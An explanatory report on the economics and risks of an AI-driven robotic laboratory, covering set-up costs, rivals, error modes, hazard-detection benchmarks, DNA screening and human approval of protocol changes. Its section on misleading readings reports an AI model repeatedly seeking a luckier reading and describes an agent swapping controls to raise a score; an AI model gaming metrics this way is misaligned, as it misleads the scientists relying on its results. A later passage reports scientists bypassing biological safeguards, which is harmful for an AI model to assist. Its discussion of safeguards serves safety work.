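break-even runs = set-up cost / (technician's cost per run − robot's cost per run)

Suppose a technician spends two hours on each run at $50 an hour, so labor costs $100 a run. A robot run costs $40 for equipment, loading and supervision. Materials cost the same either way, so they don't affect the comparison. With Mahajan's figure of $4,000 for set-up, the robot becomes cheaper overall at the 67th run. If AI cut the set-up cost to $400, the robot would become cheaper overall at the seventh.

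| Runs | Technician | Robot, $4,000 set-up | Robot, $400 set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $500 | $4,200 | $600 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $4,400 | $800 |
| 50 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $2,400 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $4,400 |
| 500 | $50,000 | $24,000 | $20,400 |

Cheaper set-up matters most for protocols that run between about 10 and 60 times, because a protocol that runs five times is still cheaper to do by hand and one that runs 500 times was already worth automating.

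Research protocols also change, which makes the old set-up cost even harder to recover. Suppose a scientist revises a protocol after every 10 runs, and each revision costs a quarter as much as the original set-up. Fifty runs would cost $10,000 with the expensive set-up, twice what the technician would cost, and $2,800 with the cheap one.

Medra says its AI makes set-up much easier. Its robots and software stay the same from one protocol to the next, so a new request doesn't require a large rebuild. But the $400 is only an assumption, since Medra hasn't published its own figure.

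The true set-up cost matters because more than 85% of Medra's customers ask for something it has never done. If 85 out of 100 customers needed a new set-up at $4,000 and the other 15 could reuse an old one for free, the average would be $3,400, and the average customer would need 57 runs to break even. If a new set-up cost $400, the average would fall to $340 and the break-even point to six runs. Medra can't rely on repeat requests to bring its costs down, so it has to make new set-ups cheap.

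The problem may be smaller than the 85% suggests, because that figure is a share of customers, and a few of them could account for most of the runs. When ML001 opened, its hundred arms were running antibody-binding experiments, and much of the work may therefore have been similar. A "new" request could also be a familiar test with a different target, which would need few changes.

Some requests are unlike any others. Carroll once cycled to a supermarket for a fresh coconut, cracked it open in the laboratory and filtered the water, because something in it helps plant cells regrow their walls. He doesn't expect robots to take over rare jobs like this until about when they can do skilled work such as plumbing. If robots had done all his gene cloning, he would have spent the time saved at the microscope.

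### Keeping the robots busy

The $40 figure for a robot run also depends on the robot rarely being idle. If an arm and its instruments cost $100,000 and last five years, the equipment costs $20,000 a year. At 1,000 runs a year, that is $20 a run, which leaves $20 for loading and supervision. At 100 runs a year, it is $200 a run, and a technician is cheaper even if the robot's set-up is free.

The best economic argument for a shared laboratory like ML001 is that ten customers with 100 runs each could keep one station busy, even though none of them could justify buying it. A busy laboratory can also combine orders and make its own supplies. Gandall estimates that doing so, along with using the largest possible sequencing runs, more than halves the cost of producing plasmids. Mahajan expects these savings to eventually turn most successful laboratory automation companies into cloud laboratories.

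But orders are easiest to combine when they are alike. Ten customers running the same binding test can share plates, washes and controls. Medra's flexibility attracts unusual work, which is the hardest kind to do cheaply because each test may need its own set-up and supplies.

AI can reduce set-up costs for Medra's customers too. One reader of Mahajan's essay predicted that by the end of 2026, laboratory staff who can program could use coding agents to write simple translation software for their own machines in a few weeks, for much less than $4,000. A drug company with idle liquid handlers might try that before sending its samples to Medra in San Francisco.

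More runs are valuable only if the test predicts how well drugs work in patients. Mahajan cites a 2022 article by Jack Scannell and colleagues, who measured this as the correlation between a test's results and a drug's usefulness in people. Raising that correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 can improve a company's success rate more than screening 10 or even 100 times as many candidates. Cheap robot runs could help a company check whether its assay distinguishes good drugs from bad ones, by testing drugs whose results in patients are already known. Few companies do this now because it is slow, expensive and produces nothing they can patent.

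### Rivals with more money

Medra's competitors differ in what they sell and how much of the work they do themselves. The funding figures below are from December 2025.

| Company | Money raised | Approach | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medra | $63 million | Flexible robot arms and planning software, at ML001 or on site | Drug and biotechnology companies, universities, DARPA |
| Lila | $550 million | AI that forms hypotheses and tests them in its own laboratories | – |
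| Ginkgo | Publicly traded | Linked instrument carts, and experiments in its own laboratory | Large drug and industrial biotechnology companies, OpenAI |
| Automata | – | Automated benches joined by a magnetic transport system | Large drug and industrial biotechnology companies |

Lila had raised almost nine times as much as Medra, in a $200 million seed round and a $350 million Series A. It wants to build what HLTH calls "scientific superintelligence", so its laboratories mainly serve its own AI. The case study suggests that Medra's robots were useful to Lila in 2025, but Lila may need them less as its own laboratories grow.

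Ginkgo is ML001's closest competitor as a laboratory for hire. It bought Zymergen, which first developed its carts, and now both uses the carts to run experiments and sells them. According to LabCritics, Ginkgo eventually aims to let customers order almost any bench experiment in biotechnology through a cloud laboratory. Drug companies that buy the carts would in effect help pay to develop that laboratory.

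Ginkgo's carts and Automata's benches suit organisations that already run thousands of experiments a week and have automation staff. These systems are expensive, so they need even more runs than a single liquid handler to break even. Medra has a better chance with customers whose experiments change too often for such systems, provided its set-up costs are as low as it suggests.

Several smaller companies are using software to compete for the same customers. Synthace's software lets one protocol run on liquid handlers from different manufacturers, and Tetsuwan Scientific's turns a description of an experiment into robot code, including plate layout and volumes. Zeon Systems is the most like Medra, but it uses cameras and AI to correct the mistakes of cheap, imprecise robots. If that works, more laboratories could afford their own robots and would have less need for a shared laboratory.

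AI companies could be Medra's customers or its competitors. OpenAI and Google ran their published campaigns in other companies' laboratories, work of a kind that ML001 could take on. An AI company with its own wet lab, like Lila, keeps all the data, including the failures, and can train its models on them without negotiating with anyone, but it also has to find enough experiments to keep its robots in use. Medra's harness is designed to work with other companies' language models, so if one of those companies opened a laboratory for hire, Medra would be competing with its own supplier.

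## What can go wrong when an AI runs biology experiments?

ML001 has to keep its robots busy to cover its costs, and busy robots repeat mistakes quickly. If a technician mixes a batch of wash buffer at the wrong concentration, and twenty arms each use it on two plates overnight, the mistake affects 40 plates, or 3,840 wells, before anyone comes in. The robots could also start a fire or carry out an experiment that nobody should run.

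### Mistakes that don't stop the robots

The A-Lab in Berkeley now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American. Jams and spills that halt its robots delay the work but don't produce false data. It is worse when the robots continue after an error, as happened when the A-Lab's software accepted doubtful X-ray matches as new materials. The laboratory's *Nature* paper later needed a correction.

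Instruments can also go wrong slowly. If the lamp in a plate reader loses 1% of its brightness a day, an identical well reads 26% lower after 30 days. An agent that compares today's results with last month's would conclude that its recent changes had made the assay worse, and might undo good ones. Putting a positive control on every plate and expressing each reading as a percentage of the control's corrects for this, because the fading lamp lowers both readings by the same proportion.

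If a plate goes into the reader back to front, every reading is accurate but assigned to the wrong well. The software won't detect the error if the controls sit in matching positions at both ends of the plate. An asymmetrical layout reveals it because the control readings appear in the wrong corner.

Replicates are good at revealing random errors, such as one badly filled well, but poor at revealing errors that all the copies share. Three wells filled from the same mislabelled tube will give similar results, and ML001's cameras can't distinguish one colourless liquid from another. Repeating the experiment on another day, with a fresh batch of antibody and a different robot arm, is much more informative than adding three more wells to the same plate.

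### When the reading improves and the antibody doesn't

An agent can also mislead its owners by doing exactly what they asked. A well's brightness is only a proxy for binding, the property people care about, because some of the brightness may come from antibodies that stick to everything. If real binding and general stickiness vary independently and by the same amount, then when an antibody reads 40 units above average, 20 of those units come from binding and 20 from stickiness, on average. Choosing only the brightest antibodies doesn't help, since it selects for stickiness as well as binding.

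A better score can have the same weakness. An agent told to raise the Z′-factor, which measures how clearly the controls differ, could swap in a positive control that binds more strongly. Claude Opus 5 took a similar shortcut in the colour-mixing experiment when it repeatedly tried for a luckier reading. People should therefore choose the controls and the scoring rule, and the agent shouldn't be able to change either. They can also hide a few antibodies with known results among the samples, under coded names, to check whether the readings are still correct.

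The strongest safeguard is to confirm results with a second method. Suppose a laboratory screens 10,000 antibodies, of which 100 really bind. The test detects 95 of those but also gives a positive result for 2% of the other 9,900, or 198 antibodies, so about two thirds of the positive results are false. If the laboratory retests all 293 positives with a method that has the same error rates but fails for different reasons, about 90 real binders and four false ones remain.

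That improvement disappears if both methods share a fault. For example, if both use the same light-producing molecule and the false positives stick to it, most of the 198 will pass again. Medra seems to know this, as its job advertisement for an antibody scientist describes screening that runs from the first results "through orthogonal confirmation", meaning confirmation by a method that works on a different principle. The advertisement also mentions tests on cells, which would catch some antibodies that bind only to purified protein.

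An audit log is useful once someone has found a mistake. If the log linked each plate to its batch of wash buffer, the laboratory could discard the 40 plates that used the bad batch and keep the rest. Without that log, it might have to repeat a week's work. ML001's sensors record how the pipettes moved, but the log also needs batch numbers, the protocol version, and which agent or person changed the protocol and why.

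### Fires, fumes and spills

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of AI agents in chemistry, warns that one wrong command about temperature or the order of ingredients can cause a spill, a fire or an explosion. The A-Lab's reported accidents are small, such as spilled samples. At ML001, people and machines share the floor, and the wheeled courier robot brushed past Core Memory's reporter five times in an hour without causing harm.

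Serious accidents happen without AI. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 explosion at GMFC Labs in India, where static electricity ignited an ethanol pipeline. It also cites US records of accidental chemical releases in industry and laboratories, which list 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries between April 2020 and July 2024.

Antibody work involves fewer flammable liquids than chemistry does, but it can still produce toxic gas. Binding tests often end with a dilute acid that stops the colour from developing, and laboratories commonly disinfect biological waste with bleach. Mixing the two in a waste bottle releases chlorine gas. Two agents working for different customers could each write a safe protocol but send their waste to the same bottle. *Molecular LLM Agents* recommends treating safety as a property of the whole laboratory, and this hazard is a good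 reason to do so, because checking each protocol separately would not reveal it.

Contamination is the more common worry in cell biology. A drip from one customer's plate can carry bacteria or cells into another's. The laboratory then has both a safety problem and a wrong result, but the cells may look normal for days. Sealed plates and regular cleaning help prevent contamination. Wells that contain only nutrient liquid help reveal it early, because nothing should grow in them.

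### Can language models see the danger?

A robot would be safer if its software noticed hazards that nobody had written down. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 33 AI models could do this in 164 laboratory tasks. The researchers photographed workbenches, sinks and fume hoods with cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists, and asked the models what was dangerous, what might happen and what the robot should do. Some tasks were harmless, while in others the right answer was to stop and call a person, or to refuse altogether.

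The table compares two of the strongest models with people trained for the task. All figures are percentages except the overall score, which is out of 100.

| Measure | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 92.0 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| Experts' listed dangers that they found | 84.8 | 70.4 | 67.5 |
| Dangers they named that were on the experts' list | 89.6 | 41.8 | 44.3 |
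| Plans that agreed with the experts' | 85.4 | 50.0 | 42.1 |
| Moderate and high risks that they rated too low | 5.5 | 32.9 | 22.9 |
| Overall safety score | 87.3 | 53.7 | 52.6 |

GPT-5.2 had the best overall score of any model, but it underestimated about a third of the more serious risks. It also raised many false alarms, since fewer than half of the dangers it named were on the experts' list. A robot that stopped for every alarm would get little done, and its supervisors would soon start ignoring its warnings.

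Like other robot vision systems, the models often overlooked transparent glassware. Close-up views from the wrist cameras were more useful than distant views for judging hazards, so Medra's cameras near the grippers are sensibly placed. The models also did much worse when Sun and colleagues removed the written safety rules from the models' instructions.

The gap between people and models may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The people had training in the subject, while the models saw no worked examples. A model also lost marks for naming a real danger missing from the experts' list. Stronger models have come out since March 2026 and would probably score higher. But a model would have to improve a lot before a laboratory could rely on it alone to spot hazards.

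Zhou and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they tested older models with written questions. GPT-4o answered 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but none of the 19 models scored above 70% at identifying hazards in realistic scenarios. GPT-4o-mini scored highest on the scenarios because it wrote longer lists, and it lost its lead when every model had to name the same number of hazards. On the multiple-choice questions, the models most often got priorities wrong, for example by underestimating the need for protective equipment. They did better on biology than on chemistry, which is mildly encouraging for Medra.

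### Rules the robot can't argue with

Fixed safety rules don't depend on an AI model to detect hazards. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written safety rules into checks that run while a robot works. Its collection starts with 203 rules from sources such as safety manuals and chemical hazard statements. Each rule specifies the substances involved, the condition that must hold, how serious a breach would be and how the system should intervene. If the software tracks what is already in the waste bottle, a rule against mixing acid with bleach could block the command that opens the waste valve, whichever customer's protocol the command came from.

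*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that simulates each run in advance and rejects it if a container would overflow, a robot arm would hit something or two chemicals would react dangerously. People then inspect any steps with unexpected results, and the system stores their corrections.

Medra also rehearses a customer's first run, but it hasn't published which chemical hazards the rehearsal covers. Rules that block hazardous chemical combinations depend on accurate labels. If someone pours bleach into a bottle marked "wash buffer", the software will allow a combination it should have blocked.

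### Could it help someone do harm?

The difficulty of doing biology has long been a protection against its misuse. A beginner's cells often die for no obvious reason. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told Riddle that AI could let people with little or no scientific training run experiments with questionable goals. A laboratory that accepts requests in ordinary language and does the skilled physical work could remove more of that protection than a chatbot can.

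The best evidence on chatbots comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave about half of them access to only the internet, and the rest access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their biological safety filters turned off.

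The models made no clear difference to how many people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often recommended wrong materials for one task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Other results were less reassuring. With AI, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success, had no effect or more than doubled it.

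The trial rules out a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about ML001. Models have improved considerably since then. More importantly, the participants did all the work by hand and only nine of the 153 finished, whereas a robot laboratory sells the manual skill they lacked. But nobody questioned the participants' aims, and a customer has to send a request to a company that can refuse it. Whether an autonomous laboratory makes misuse easier therefore depends heavily on which customers it accepts and what it checks.

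The language model's own safeguards help somewhat, but people get around them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic found that working scientists had bypassed its biological safeguards. Anthropic did not assert that they meant harm. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Medra's harness can swap one language model for another, so Medra can't assume that every model will refuse the same requests.

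### Checking customers, experiments and DNA

Before accepting a job, a laboratory can confirm that customers are who they say they are and that the request fits their work. It can also have a biosafety specialist review the experiment's purpose, the organisms involved and the likely result. If the job needs made-to-order DNA, the supplier can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins.

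DNA screening is the most developed of these checks, but it examines only the sequence. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that comparing orders with known threats becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence and keep its function. Reviewing the whole experiment would reveal information that a DNA supplier never sees. Medra is well placed to conduct such reviews because its software already requires information about a test's purpose.

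Until recently, DNA screening in the United States was voluntary. On 5 November 2026, the White House published a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen the sequences. According to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, the policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it won't fully apply until October 2027.

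Wang also reports the reactions of several biosecurity experts. Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would get enough money to set the required standards in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use.

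These rules only partly cover remote laboratories. Under a 2024 federal framework, a cloud laboratory counted as a DNA provider if it made and distributed synthetic DNA, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A laboratory that only ran tests on customers' samples did not. The November policy applies to DNA suppliers and their federally funded customers. If DARPA's award counts as life sciences funding, Medra would have to buy its DNA from certified suppliers. A university that used ML001 on a federal grant would have to do the same, but a drug company spending its own money would not.

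The United States also has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service. The main programme with legal penalties covers only listed germs and toxins. A July 2026 policy addresses research that would make a biological agent more dangerous, including when a computer produced the design. But the Service doesn't identify any general federal duty for a remote laboratory to check who its customers are or what their experiments are for.

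Congress may extend the DNA rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that lawmakers can close the gap with existing text. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers, with audits and simulated attacks to test the system, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Even if the bill passes, an experiment that needs no new DNA could still go ahead without a check.

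Medra has published very little about its own checks, though it may have some it hasn't described. Neither its launch release nor Core Memory's account of the laboratory mentions safety or the screening of customers and experiments. The closed beta is a strong check on customers, because Medra picks every user. Its other checks will matter more if it opens ML001 to anyone who can pay. Ginkgo has already launched a service that accepts experiments from scientists around the world, and it was getting a handful of new inquiries a day in mid-2026.

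### Should a person approve every change?

Medra's agent can change a protocol by itself or wait for approval. Waiting may be safer, but only if the approver has enough time and information to evaluate the change.

If each of ML001's hundred arms got a changed protocol every four hours, there would be 600 changes a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 50 hours, which is more than six people's full shifts. One person could get through them all in five hours by spending 30 seconds on each, but would mostly be approving changes without checking them properly. Zhou and colleagues worry about this kind of misplaced trust. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, more than 30% expressed moderate to high trust in language models' suggestions.

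Waiting for approval also delays work overnight. If each round of a test takes six hours, an agent working alone can finish five rounds in 30 hours. If someone who works from nine to five must approve each new round, a test that starts at 9 a.m. on Monday will finish at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, after 54 hours. That delay would cancel much of the advantage of using robots that can work overnight.

A competent approver can judge whether a change makes sense, whether the controls are still in place and whether the new step could hurt someone, but can't see from a screen whether the bottle contains what its label says, or know before the run whether harder mixing will make the antibodies sticky. Gradual drift is also hard to notice. Suppose one change shortens the wash, the next adds more of the light-producing molecule, and a third reduces the protein that covers the bare plastic. Each looks reasonable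 and makes the wells brighter, but together they could produce a test in which every well glows. An approver would spot this more easily by comparing the latest protocol with the original than by looking at each change alone.

There are still good reasons to require approval in some cases. People may know things the agent doesn't, for instance that a batch of antibody is nearly used up or that a freezer failed at the weekend. Approval also makes a named person responsible for the decision. And some mistakes are too serious to discover afterwards, such as using up a patient's only tissue sample.

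*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a compromise in which people approve the limits of a whole campaign and the agent acts freely within them. In the demonstration, people designed and prepared a plate of chemical reactions and set the limits. The agent then ordered measurements, analysed them, flagged failed liquid transfers and ranked the conditions. This worked for one type of reaction on one set of instruments, and the agent never started a new reaction. Its checks control which commands reach the instrument but don't cover whether the experiment is dangerous, so someone has to assess the hazards before approving the limits.

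For a binding test, the agent could be allowed to adjust concentrations, waiting times and washes within set ranges. A new ingredient, a new type of cell, a missing control or a large increase in cost would need a person's approval. The extra mixing step that rescued the customer's antibodies would also need approval because it wasn't in the original protocol, but a scientist could review it in a few minutes. If one change in 20 fell outside the limits, 30 of the 600 daily changes would need review, which would take one person seven and a half hours at 15 minutes each. This seems a much better use of people's time than having them approve every change, at least for routine tests on harmless proteins.

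A customer's scientist is usually the best judge of whether a change serves the experiment, but that scientist's approval doesn't protect against a customer who intends harm. For gene editing or work with germs that can infect people, someone at the laboratory who doesn't answer to the customer should approve the experiment before it starts, as well as any later change to the organism or its genes.
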